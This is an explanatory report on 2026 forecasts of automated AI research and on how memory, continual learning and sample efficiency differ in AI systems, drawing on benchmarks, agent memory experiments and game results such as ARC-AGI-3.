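The group had never been comfortable with the horizon threshold, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced a method they preferred. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they project the gain, uplift minus 1, and assume it doubles every d months. Under that assumption, uplift rises from its current value u to the threshold U in d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

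Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. Those doublings would take about 21 months from August 2026, reaching the threshold in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, they would take about 15 months, reaching it in November 2027.

The doubling times come mostly from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Their estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The second survey asked about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower. As AI Futures Project points out, a constant overestimate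 by employees would not distort the doubling time much, but growing enthusiasm would.

The starting value is just as uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting value of 1.04 and a 5-month doubling time, the threshold is more than 44 months away, in spring 2030. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. This method's forecast therefore depends more on how much AI helps now than on exactly how much help would make engineers dispensable.

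The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI automates more of the work. This uplift version has a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, according to Kokotajlo's forecast page as quoted in a reader's comment at AI Futures Project. The group also used a third method, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Another reader objected that a company can sell more AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for each, and the authors accept that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views.

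### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, evidence from inside Anthropic made these forecasts out of date. On 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index of test results showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

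Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips for experiments. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The error concerned the same issue as the big revision of December 2025, which had assumed that partial automation would have little effect.

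The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027 in the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect that milestone in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, their equivalent of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

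| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder 2030 | Automated Coder mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder mid-2028 | Automated Coder mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder about October 2027 (uplift version); Superhuman AI Researcher end of 2028 | Little change overall | Automated Coder 60% likely by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

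The last row covers a harder milestone than most of the others, so the forecasts moved further than the dates alone suggest. The authors published their analysis quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Others drew weaker conclusions from the same report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needs more and better evidence.

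### Where a missing ability would enter

None of these models has a variable for continual learning. If AI lacked an ability needed for research or coding, the trend would slow or level off, and the forecaster would have to guess why.

Work that AI can't speed up limits the overall speed-up. Suppose AI can't automate or speed up a fraction f of the necessary work, and speeds up the rest by a factor s. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes f + (1 − f)/s, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s). As s grows, this approaches 1/f but never exceeds it. If a tenth of an engineer's work depends on remembering months of decisions about a project, and AI can't help with that tenth, the overall speed-up can't exceed 10, even if the rest takes no time. To pass the threshold of 20, the part AI can't help with would have to be less than 5% of the work.

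Early data might not reveal the problem. The table below compares two cases that both start at today's estimated uplift of 2. In the first, the gain doubles every five months, as in Kokotajlo's calculation. In the second, a tenth of the work stays at its old speed and the gain on the rest doubles every five months.

| Months from the start | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift with no ceiling | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
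| Uplift with a tenth of the work untouched | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

After five months the two values are 3 and 2.8, a difference no employee survey could detect. After twenty months they are 17 and 7. An uplift trend that still looks exponential at low values is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling.

The calculation simplifies the work to a fixed list of tasks done one after another. In practice, a company would reorganise. It could assign more people to the tenth that AI doesn't do, have them do it while AI works on something else, or find a clumsy substitute such as retraining the model every week. The fraction f would probably shrink as AI improved. On the other hand, poor memory might slow every task a little instead of blocking a separate tenth.

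The AI Futures Model assumes that no permanent ceiling keeps AI from fully automating coding. It uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, with an upper limit above 100% so that AI reaches full automation at some finite level of ability. This choice reflects the view that it is unrealistic to expect people to always remain better at some important coding tasks. That seems reasonable over the long run, but it means that in the model a missing ability can delay full automation but not prevent it.

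The forecasters account for such delays mostly through their final adjustments. The year and a half that Lifland added in December 2025 was mainly for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for possible data shortages. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly for unknown factors. If continual learning turns out to need a new mechanism, these adjustments have to cover that delay as well as programming errors and other unforeseen problems.

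### How far to trust the trend

In December 2025, Kokotajlo argued for relying on the trend. He wrote that over ten years, critics had named one limit of deep learning after another, and AI had got past them. A forecaster who had added several years to their dates for each alleged limit would have done badly. The AI Futures group's largest recent error was to expect too little progress.

His exceptions were continual learning and data efficiency, where he wouldn't have been surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubted that automating AI research required either. Besides file systems and regular retraining, he suggested pooling the experience of all deployed copies of a model, which might make up for how little each copy learns from its own. He also expected faster research to produce the missing methods soon afterwards.

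The METR report gives this view some support. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't assess the reasoning.

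Evidence so far has gone against one argument for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Kokotajlo had also thought a slowdown more likely than not. By November 2026 progress at Anthropic had sped up instead, although the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

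A better reason for caution is that the trend has outlasted only the limits that its tasks test. METR's original tasks, and the index behind the Anthropic estimate, favour work that a computer can check. The November update included some work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

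AI judgement is improving in at least some areas. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of research taste on eight tasks from AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not deciding which problem to work on.

Data from everyday use suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI inside their own companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work. Poor memory for the project could produce the same pattern, since real tasks, unlike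 most benchmark tasks, depend on earlier work. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A forecaster can expect very long horizons well before full automation. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little new thinking. But it put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

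## How memory, continual learning and sample efficiency differ

A forecaster who thinks AI lacks lasting learning has to say which ability is missing, because people use "memory" and "learning" for at least five different abilities. An AI system or a person can have one of them and lack another.

### Five abilities

Working memory is the ability to hold information in active attention and work on it. A language model's context window roughly provides this. Long-term storage is the ability to keep information from recent experience for use in later sessions. Retrieval is the ability to find stored information quickly and accurately, without inventing any.

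A model with a large context window and no saved notes has working memory but no long-term storage, like the one that lost the accountant's remark between Monday and Tuesday. A company server that holds every e-mail since 2010 has plenty of storage, but the company lacks retrieval if nobody can find the message explaining why one customer gets a discount.

Continual learning means making lasting improvements from ongoing experience after initial training, without losing earlier abilities. Storing and retrieving information helps but doesn't guarantee continual learning, because a system can record its mistakes and still repeat them.

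Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. Suppose one trainee can sort invoices with 95% accuracy after 50 corrected examples, and another needs 5,000. The first is a hundred times as sample-efficient by that measure. The second may still be a good continual learner, whose accuracy never drops and eventually matches the first trainee's.

The Google DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions a little differently. It uses "learning" for acquiring knowledge or skill and "memory" for maintaining it. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in a correction has failed to learn, while one that takes in the correction but loses it days later has failed to remember. Burnell and colleagues concede that the two may be hard to separate in tests. They also count forgetting as an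 ability, since a system needs to discard wrong or outdated information.

### Hard cases

A system can have excellent storage and retrieval without continual learning. Suppose a clerk writes down everything that happens at work and can find any entry in seconds. After a year, she can report what she did on 3 March and how her manager corrected it. But she drafts contracts no better than in her first week, because no new contract is quite like an old one and she never draws a general lesson from her entries.

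*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares AI systems that carry something over from earlier tasks with the same systems starting fresh each time. The saved material often lowered scores, because the systems relied on outdated beliefs or generalised wrongly from a few cases. On most tasks, leaving earlier work in the context window worked better than purpose-built memory. The benchmark covers six fields of work and has so far tested only systems whose weights stay fixed.

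Henry Molaison's condition was nearly the opposite of the clerk's. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both of Molaison's medial temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. The operation reduced the seizures, but afterwards Molaison could hold information for only about 30 seconds and could not turn it into long-term memories, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. His general intelligence survived, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

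He could still acquire some skills without remembering the practice. In one experiment he drew while watching his hand in a mirror, which is awkward at first for anyone. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task. He also learned the layout of his house by walking through it daily, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*.

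Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that Molaison needed the mirror task explained to him again each time. In their view, he kept a gain in precision, which is only one part of a skill, but lacked the lasting knowledge of what to do that a tennis player needs. Similarly, a language model trained further on a month of corrections might make fewer mistakes but be unable to report any of the corrections, and it might still need instructions every morning.

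The definitions are hardest to apply to a model that masters an unfamiliar game in one session but starts from scratch in the next. GPT-6 Astra came close to this on ARC-AGI-3, where it wrote its own software tools during play, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Such a model can be very sample-efficient within a session, but whether it is a continual learner depends on the definition. *Panini* (2026), a paper on structured memory, classes in-context learning as a form of continual learning. Under the definition above, which requires the improvement to last, the model is not a continual learner.

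Some methods adjust part of a network's parameters during a session and then discard the changes, which is not enough to count as continual learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) groups these methods with in-context learning because the model loses what it gained when the context is gone.

### The scores in "A Definition of AGI"

The best-known attempt to score these abilities is the October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. It adapts tests from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities in people, and covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of test and looking at which scores rise and fall together.

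| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models got their retrieval points for producing ideas and words fluently from what they had learned in training. They got none for accuracy, because they made things up too often.

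Storage has three parts: linking unrelated things (4 points), keeping the gist of stories and events (3 points) and exact recall (3 points). The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, usually after the AI has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one test, the AI meets several fictional people and must later say which one is the botanist. In another, a user mentions a change in weight and a week later asks for a body mass index, which the AI should calculate from the new weight. The AI may also have to encrypt a message with a cipher it learned by name, or explain the motives of the characters in a 3,000-word story. For a list of 10 to 20 words, it must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be on the list.

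These tests mostly reward AIs for remembering information they were given, so the clerk would get close to full marks if the tester let her keep her diary. None of the tests measures whether an AI does a job better after a month of doing it.

Because the total is the average of the ten scores, a zero for storage caps it at 90%. GPT-5 could therefore have gained at most 33 points without improving on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia that the high total could hide, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

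In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its latest total score is for a model more than a year old. Newer models would probably do better at reasoning and vision. Their storage scores would depend heavily on whether the tester allowed the notes that many products now save.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). His forecast is partly about memory, because even a model with full marks on everything else would need more than half of the storage points to pass 95%. He expects storage to need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and thinks ordinary research and engineering can probably deal with the rest.

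### Objections to the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. GPT-5 would score 63%, its average on the other nine abilities, if storage were excluded. It would score 44% if storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine shared the rest equally.

Using an ordinary average is also a choice, and it lets a high score make up for a low one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces it with a family of averages, some of which give much more weight to the weakest scores. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. A single zero would make it zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He then takes the mean across the family. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure, compared with an ordinary average of 58% on the slightly different scores he used.

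Under Fourati's formula, a system that was perfect at everything except storage would score about 38%, compared with 90% under an ordinary average. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% would add 3 points to its ordinary average but would lift Fourati's total from 24% to about 55%. His total therefore depends heavily on whether the worst score is zero or just low. He notes that 24% is closer than the ordinary average of 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't require long-term memory, so the match is weak evidence that his formula gives memory the right importance. Determining that importance would require data on how much poor memory limits real work, which neither paper has.

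Tests designed for people may also mean something different for machines. A person who can still recite a phone number after two days of other activity probably has the kind of memory that helps in learning a job, but a computer can store the number for decades without learning anything. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that reasoning tests, which predict people's performance on other tasks, may not do so for AI. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues avoid the brain's division into short-term and long-term memory and would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

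The ban on external tools has drawn the sharpest criticism. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is unsurprising that GPT-5 scored zero on storage with its tools switched off. It also argues that the testers were inconsistent, because they let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering some questions, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. More broadly, it objects that switching parts off assumes a mind is a single self-contained unit, as a person's is, when an AGI might consist of several parts that are stupid on their own.

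Hendrycks and colleagues ban these tools because they think the tools hide weaknesses. A very long context window can substitute for storage for a while, but it is expensive and fails once a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They would presumably accept built-in memory, since they suggest a small add-on to the network that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools because they expect nobody to use the model alone. They acknowledge that letting a system look up a historical date online tests its ability to search rather than its memory, so they would give the people in the comparison group the same tools.

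Whether a system should be allowed to use its notes during a test depends on the test's purpose. To find out where the system keeps what it knows, the tester has to take the notes away. An employer testing whether the system can do a job should let it use them, because human employees have notebooks too.

### Storing experience and learning from it

Letting a system keep notes would raise its storage score without showing that it learns. Christian Henning makes this distinction in *Continual Learning* (2025), a response to Hendrycks and colleagues. He cites the Neural Turing Machine, an earlier kind of network that can write facts to a separate memory and read them back. A system with such a memory that already had every skill it needed would make real progress on storage. To learn continually, it would also have to revise what it knows from experience, apply the lessons to other tasks and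 adapt as the world changes.

Henning gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A perfect log would solve that problem, but the robot could still overwater the cacti. Khoja and Hiscott treat long-term storage and continual learning as the same thing. If Henning is right, this makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Henning goes too far in also concluding that nobody can forecast AGI because an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extend. A zero on pass-or-fail tests worth ten points can hide partial progress, and other tests already give results above zero. On *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system gained 25.4% over its own fresh-start score, on a scale that makes different tasks comparable. A single result isn't a trend, but testing later systems on the same benchmark could show one.

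The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* separates the difficulties that have eased from those that remain. For decades, researchers worked mainly on catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new material damages its old abilities. They later added loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes it harder for a network to learn anything new. According to the essay, both problems are much smaller in large models that have already learned from enormous amounts of text. Developers train a language model in several stages on very different material, and the model would be useless if each stage wiped out the one before or blocked the next.

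On this account, language models are still weak at cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster (forward transfer), and the new concept may also improve her understanding of the old ones (backward transfer). Language models have learned from far more material than any mathematician, yet they don't always pick up a new field as quickly or reliably as that background should allow. They can often learn a new task within a session, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned into other sessions and tasks.

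*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes how researchers measure forgetting and transfer. Suppose a system learns to process invoices and then payroll. If its accuracy on invoices peaks at 90% and drops to 84% after the payroll training, forgetting is 6 points. If the accuracy rises to 93% instead, backward transfer is 3 points. If the system starts payroll at 70%, while an otherwise identical system without the invoice training starts at 60%, forward transfer is 10 points. A system that forgets nothing but also transfers nothing is still a poor continual learner, because learning one task doesn't help it with another.

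The essay leaves open whether cumulative learning needs something fundamentally new. Saving notes, looking them up and periodically training the model on them might be enough, and the main obstacle might be the cost of updating a large model often, or separately for each user. Or the problem may be the sharp divide between what a model learns in a session and what it learns in training. The brain also has several learning systems, but their timescales overlap, and changes in the connections between neurons can last from milliseconds to a lifetime.

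### Tests that would show the gaps closed

Storage and retrieval are the easiest to check. A tester could run the exercises from "A Definition of AGI" once with notes and once without, then check whether the system uses the information without being asked. If an assistant can answer "how does this supplier quote prices?" but still gets the supplier's invoice wrong, it has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it when needed.

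Good recall is not enough to show that an AI system learns continually. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls for evidence that a gain survives delay and interference, that the system can revise it when circumstances change, and that it helps with tasks the system has not seen before. An employer could test all of this by giving an AI and a group of new human hires the same job for six months, with the same cases and feedback. The employer could change a policy in the fourth month and see who adjusts. At the end, the AI and the hires would tackle unfamiliar cases, repeat some of the early work, and try a related job they had not been trained for.

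The employer would also need to test a fresh copy of the AI, with the same original weights but none of the six months' experience. Suppose the human hires go from 60% to 85% on cases of equal difficulty, while the experienced AI scores 90% and the fresh copy 88%. The AI is the better worker, but six months of experience raised its score by only 2 points, compared with 25 for the people. An AI that starts at 88% has little room to improve, so the fairest trial would use work that depends on one company's customers and habits, where the fresh copy starts about as badly as a new hire.

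If the AI improves, the employer can test where the improvement is stored. *Physical AI* suggests clearing the context, removing the saved records or restoring the old weights, and seeing which step makes the gain disappear. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from context into weights, uses a related test that compares the original model without the source material, the original model with it, and the updated model without it. If the updated model does about as well as the original did with the material, the update has captured the useful information in the material. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts lasting gains as continual learning wherever the system stores them, so an AI that improved entirely through its notes could still pass the six-month trial.

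Measuring sample efficiency requires a separate count of the cases and corrections each worker used. A developer could easily get this count wrong by pooling the experience of many copies. A thousand copies that each process 20 invoices a day would handle 20,000 in one day, which would take a person working at the same rate about four years. If the copies matched the new hires' six-month improvement by that evening, they would have shown very fast continual learning, but they would have needed about eight times as much experience as each new hire.

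## Learning while the model's weights stay fixed

Several methods can carry a lesson forward without changing the model's weights, but the accountant's remark about the supplier who quotes prices before tax can get lost in any of them.

### From the context window to saved skills

In-context learning works through attention. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value. To process a later token, the layer computes a third list, the query q, and compares it with every earlier key. It gives each earlier token a share of attention proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of q and k, and adds up the values, weighted by those shares. If an accountant has made a remark about a supplier earlier in the session, the remark's keys should match the queries from that supplier's next invoice well enough to change the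 result. But the shares add up to 1, so in a long session, attention to other text in the window, including remarks about other suppliers, leaves less for this remark.

A longer context window keeps a remark available for longer. Once the window is full, though, a simple product drops the oldest text, so a remark from nine in the morning is lost before later ones.

Summarising, which developers call compaction, avoids that. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, the product clears the window, and the model carries on from the summary. The remark survives only if the model includes it in the summary. The summary could easily omit a single sentence about one supplier from a session mostly about payroll, and the accountant would get no warning. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites an experiment in which compaction lost 60% of the facts a model had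 in context.

Notes that the model writes for itself carry information into the next session, but their wording matters a good deal. If a note reads "prices exclude tax" without naming the supplier, the model may add tax to every supplier's invoices. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not. Using notes is hard too. The post's author found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept bringing up notes irrelevant to the task.

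After a few months there may be too many notes to load at once, so the product keeps them in a store and retrieves a few at a time. A search program scores each note against a query, either by the words they share or by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and puts the best matches in the context window. The model may fail to search. If it does search, a word-matching search for "does this price include VAT?" will miss a note filed as "quotes net". And if the supplier starts including tax in June, the store may return the old note, the new one or both. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes how stores get worse as outdated documents and poor entries accumulate, and concludes that a memory system has to remove material as well as add it.

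A model can also save a skill, such as a procedure or a program it can run again. It might write a short script that adds tax to this supplier's prices. The script would apply the correction the same way every time, whether or not the model had a record of the reason, but it would also keep adding tax after June.

### What it would cost to keep everything

With a large enough context window, nobody would have to choose which information to keep. That would be attractive because plain context did better than purpose-built memory on *Continual Learning Bench*. The main obstacle is the space that attention keys and values take up.

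A model with 80 layers might store 8 keys and 8 values per token in each layer. If each key or value has 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes, one token needs 80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need about 330 GB.

An employee who read 250 words a minute for a 2,000-hour working year would read 30 million words, or roughly 40 million tokens. Keeping all of it in a model's context would take about 13 TB of memory, which would fill 65 chips with 200 GB each. In the standard design, the model would also have to read all of that memory to produce each new token.

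Several techniques shrink the store. The model in this example already uses one, sharing the same keys and values among groups of queries. If it had 64 queries per layer and gave each its own key and value, it would need eight times as much space. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut 13 TB to about 3.3 TB. If only one layer in four kept the whole text and the others kept only the last few thousand tokens, that would fall to about 0.8 TB. Other designs compress keys and values into shorter lists or discard the ones the model seldom uses. These savings can reduce accuracy, and discarding entries brings back the problem of choosing what to keep. Sparse attention, in which the model consults only part of the store for each token, saves time but not space.

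Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would reach 40 million in about 13 months. Epoch AI sees very long context as a possible route to continual learning but expects it to be too slow and expensive without much better hardware and algorithms. A fuller window can also slightly impair a model's performance, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

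### Experiments with agents that keep their experience

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search program or a database. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, tested what an agent gains from seeing its own past attempts. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a set of phone-style apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The agent worked through each setting's tasks in random order. The researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones.

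Keeping past attempts in context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates raised it only slightly further, to 51.6%. Success rose from 13.4% to 39.4% on the software project, but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on the database. With the apps, the agent succeeded about 78% of the time when it kept only successful attempts, and 63–67% when it kept failures as well.

The agents reused what they knew about each setting, so they read less of the code and hardly ever looked up how an app worked. But on the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query to check it.

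Tablan and colleagues tested an agent that saved written rules instead of full records. The agent handled banking requests from a simulated customer and could search about 700 policy documents. It went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. After each conversation, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store it could search later. In one condition, it found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

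| Average success rate per trial | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Rules learned from success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
| Rules learned from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's rules | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Corrections helped. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first trial and 48 on the fourth. Sonnet and Mistral Large also each gained from reading rules the other had written, which suggests that the rules contained real information about the bank. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own.

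Other results are less encouraging. Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks with the policy documents alone. With corrections, it solved 22 of those at least once but kept failing the other 62, even though it had received the right answer. After solving a task, it solved the same task again on the next trial only 65% of the time. The agent that learned only from success or failure solved fewer tasks but repeated its successes 88% of the time. Evidently, a model can have the right information in its context window and still fail to use it. In earlier published tests on this benchmark, the best models solved only about 40% of tasks even when the testers put the necessary documents directly into the prompt.

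The agent's first trial at each task tests whether lessons from other tasks help. By the time it reached the last of the 97 tasks, its store contained lessons from most of the others. Yet on first trials, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without any memory, while Sonnet solved 26 and 22, respectively. Tablan and colleagues consider these results level and think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows agents improving at cases they see again, but not at the job in general. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

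*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that worked for ten days to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. The result was that training a model on attempts by an outdated version of it makes the training collapse once those attempts are too old, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. The agent reproduced the result for a small and a large model.

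A timer activated the agent 211 times, and its context was cleared 47 times. It kept everything it needed in files of limited length, which it rewrote to keep them current. After each reset it read its last checkpoint, the person's standing decisions, the plan and the open questions. It referred 25 matters to the person. The researchers say it kept track of its work through every reset.

The agent also changed how it worked. A helper session that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job did, which could leave a computer idle. The agent added a rule against this to every helper's instructions. When the problem happened again, the agent turned the rule into a program that refused to let a helper stop early, and the problem did not recur. Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation, not learning. They describe one project with no comparison agent, so it is impossible to tell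 how much of the success came from the files and how much from a capable model.

### What games measure

Games are a convenient test of learning because players can start out knowing little and their improvement is easy to see. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or a game about as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. She gave it a 20% chance of matching a top player with 50 hours' experience at Slay the Spire 2, a card game. Both forecasts were for AI that had not been trained specially for the game.

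When Cotra scored the predictions in August for her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had reached the first milestone but not the second. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. At Slay the Spire 2, AI agents with software built for the game had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra notes that they probably had less than 50 hours of practice but doubts that more would have brought them to a top player's level. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of the game's daily challenges, but one win doesn't establish a win rate.

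Pokémon is one long adventure, and models have probably read many guides to it. In Slay the Spire 2, a run ends in victory or death and the next one starts over with different cards, so a player improves by carrying lessons from run to run. Cotra chose the sequel partly because there was less about it to memorise. The harder prediction, which had not been disproved as of August, is therefore a closer test of lasting learning.

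ARC-AGI-3 uses games that models cannot have read about. At its launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. To score each level, the number of actions a person needs is divided by the number the AI needs, and the result is squared and capped at 100%. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, so slow trial and error scores close to zero.

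Much of the later improvement came from changing what the model could remember within a game. In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. The standard set-up threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a list of past moves and short notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

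GPT-6 Astra showed the same effect more strongly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long sessions.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
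| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With its reasoning preserved, the model did almost as well without the extra effort. At maximum effort in the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate test by ARC Prize, the skills it saved for one maze game included a program for finding its way and others for handling combat and predicting patrols' movements.

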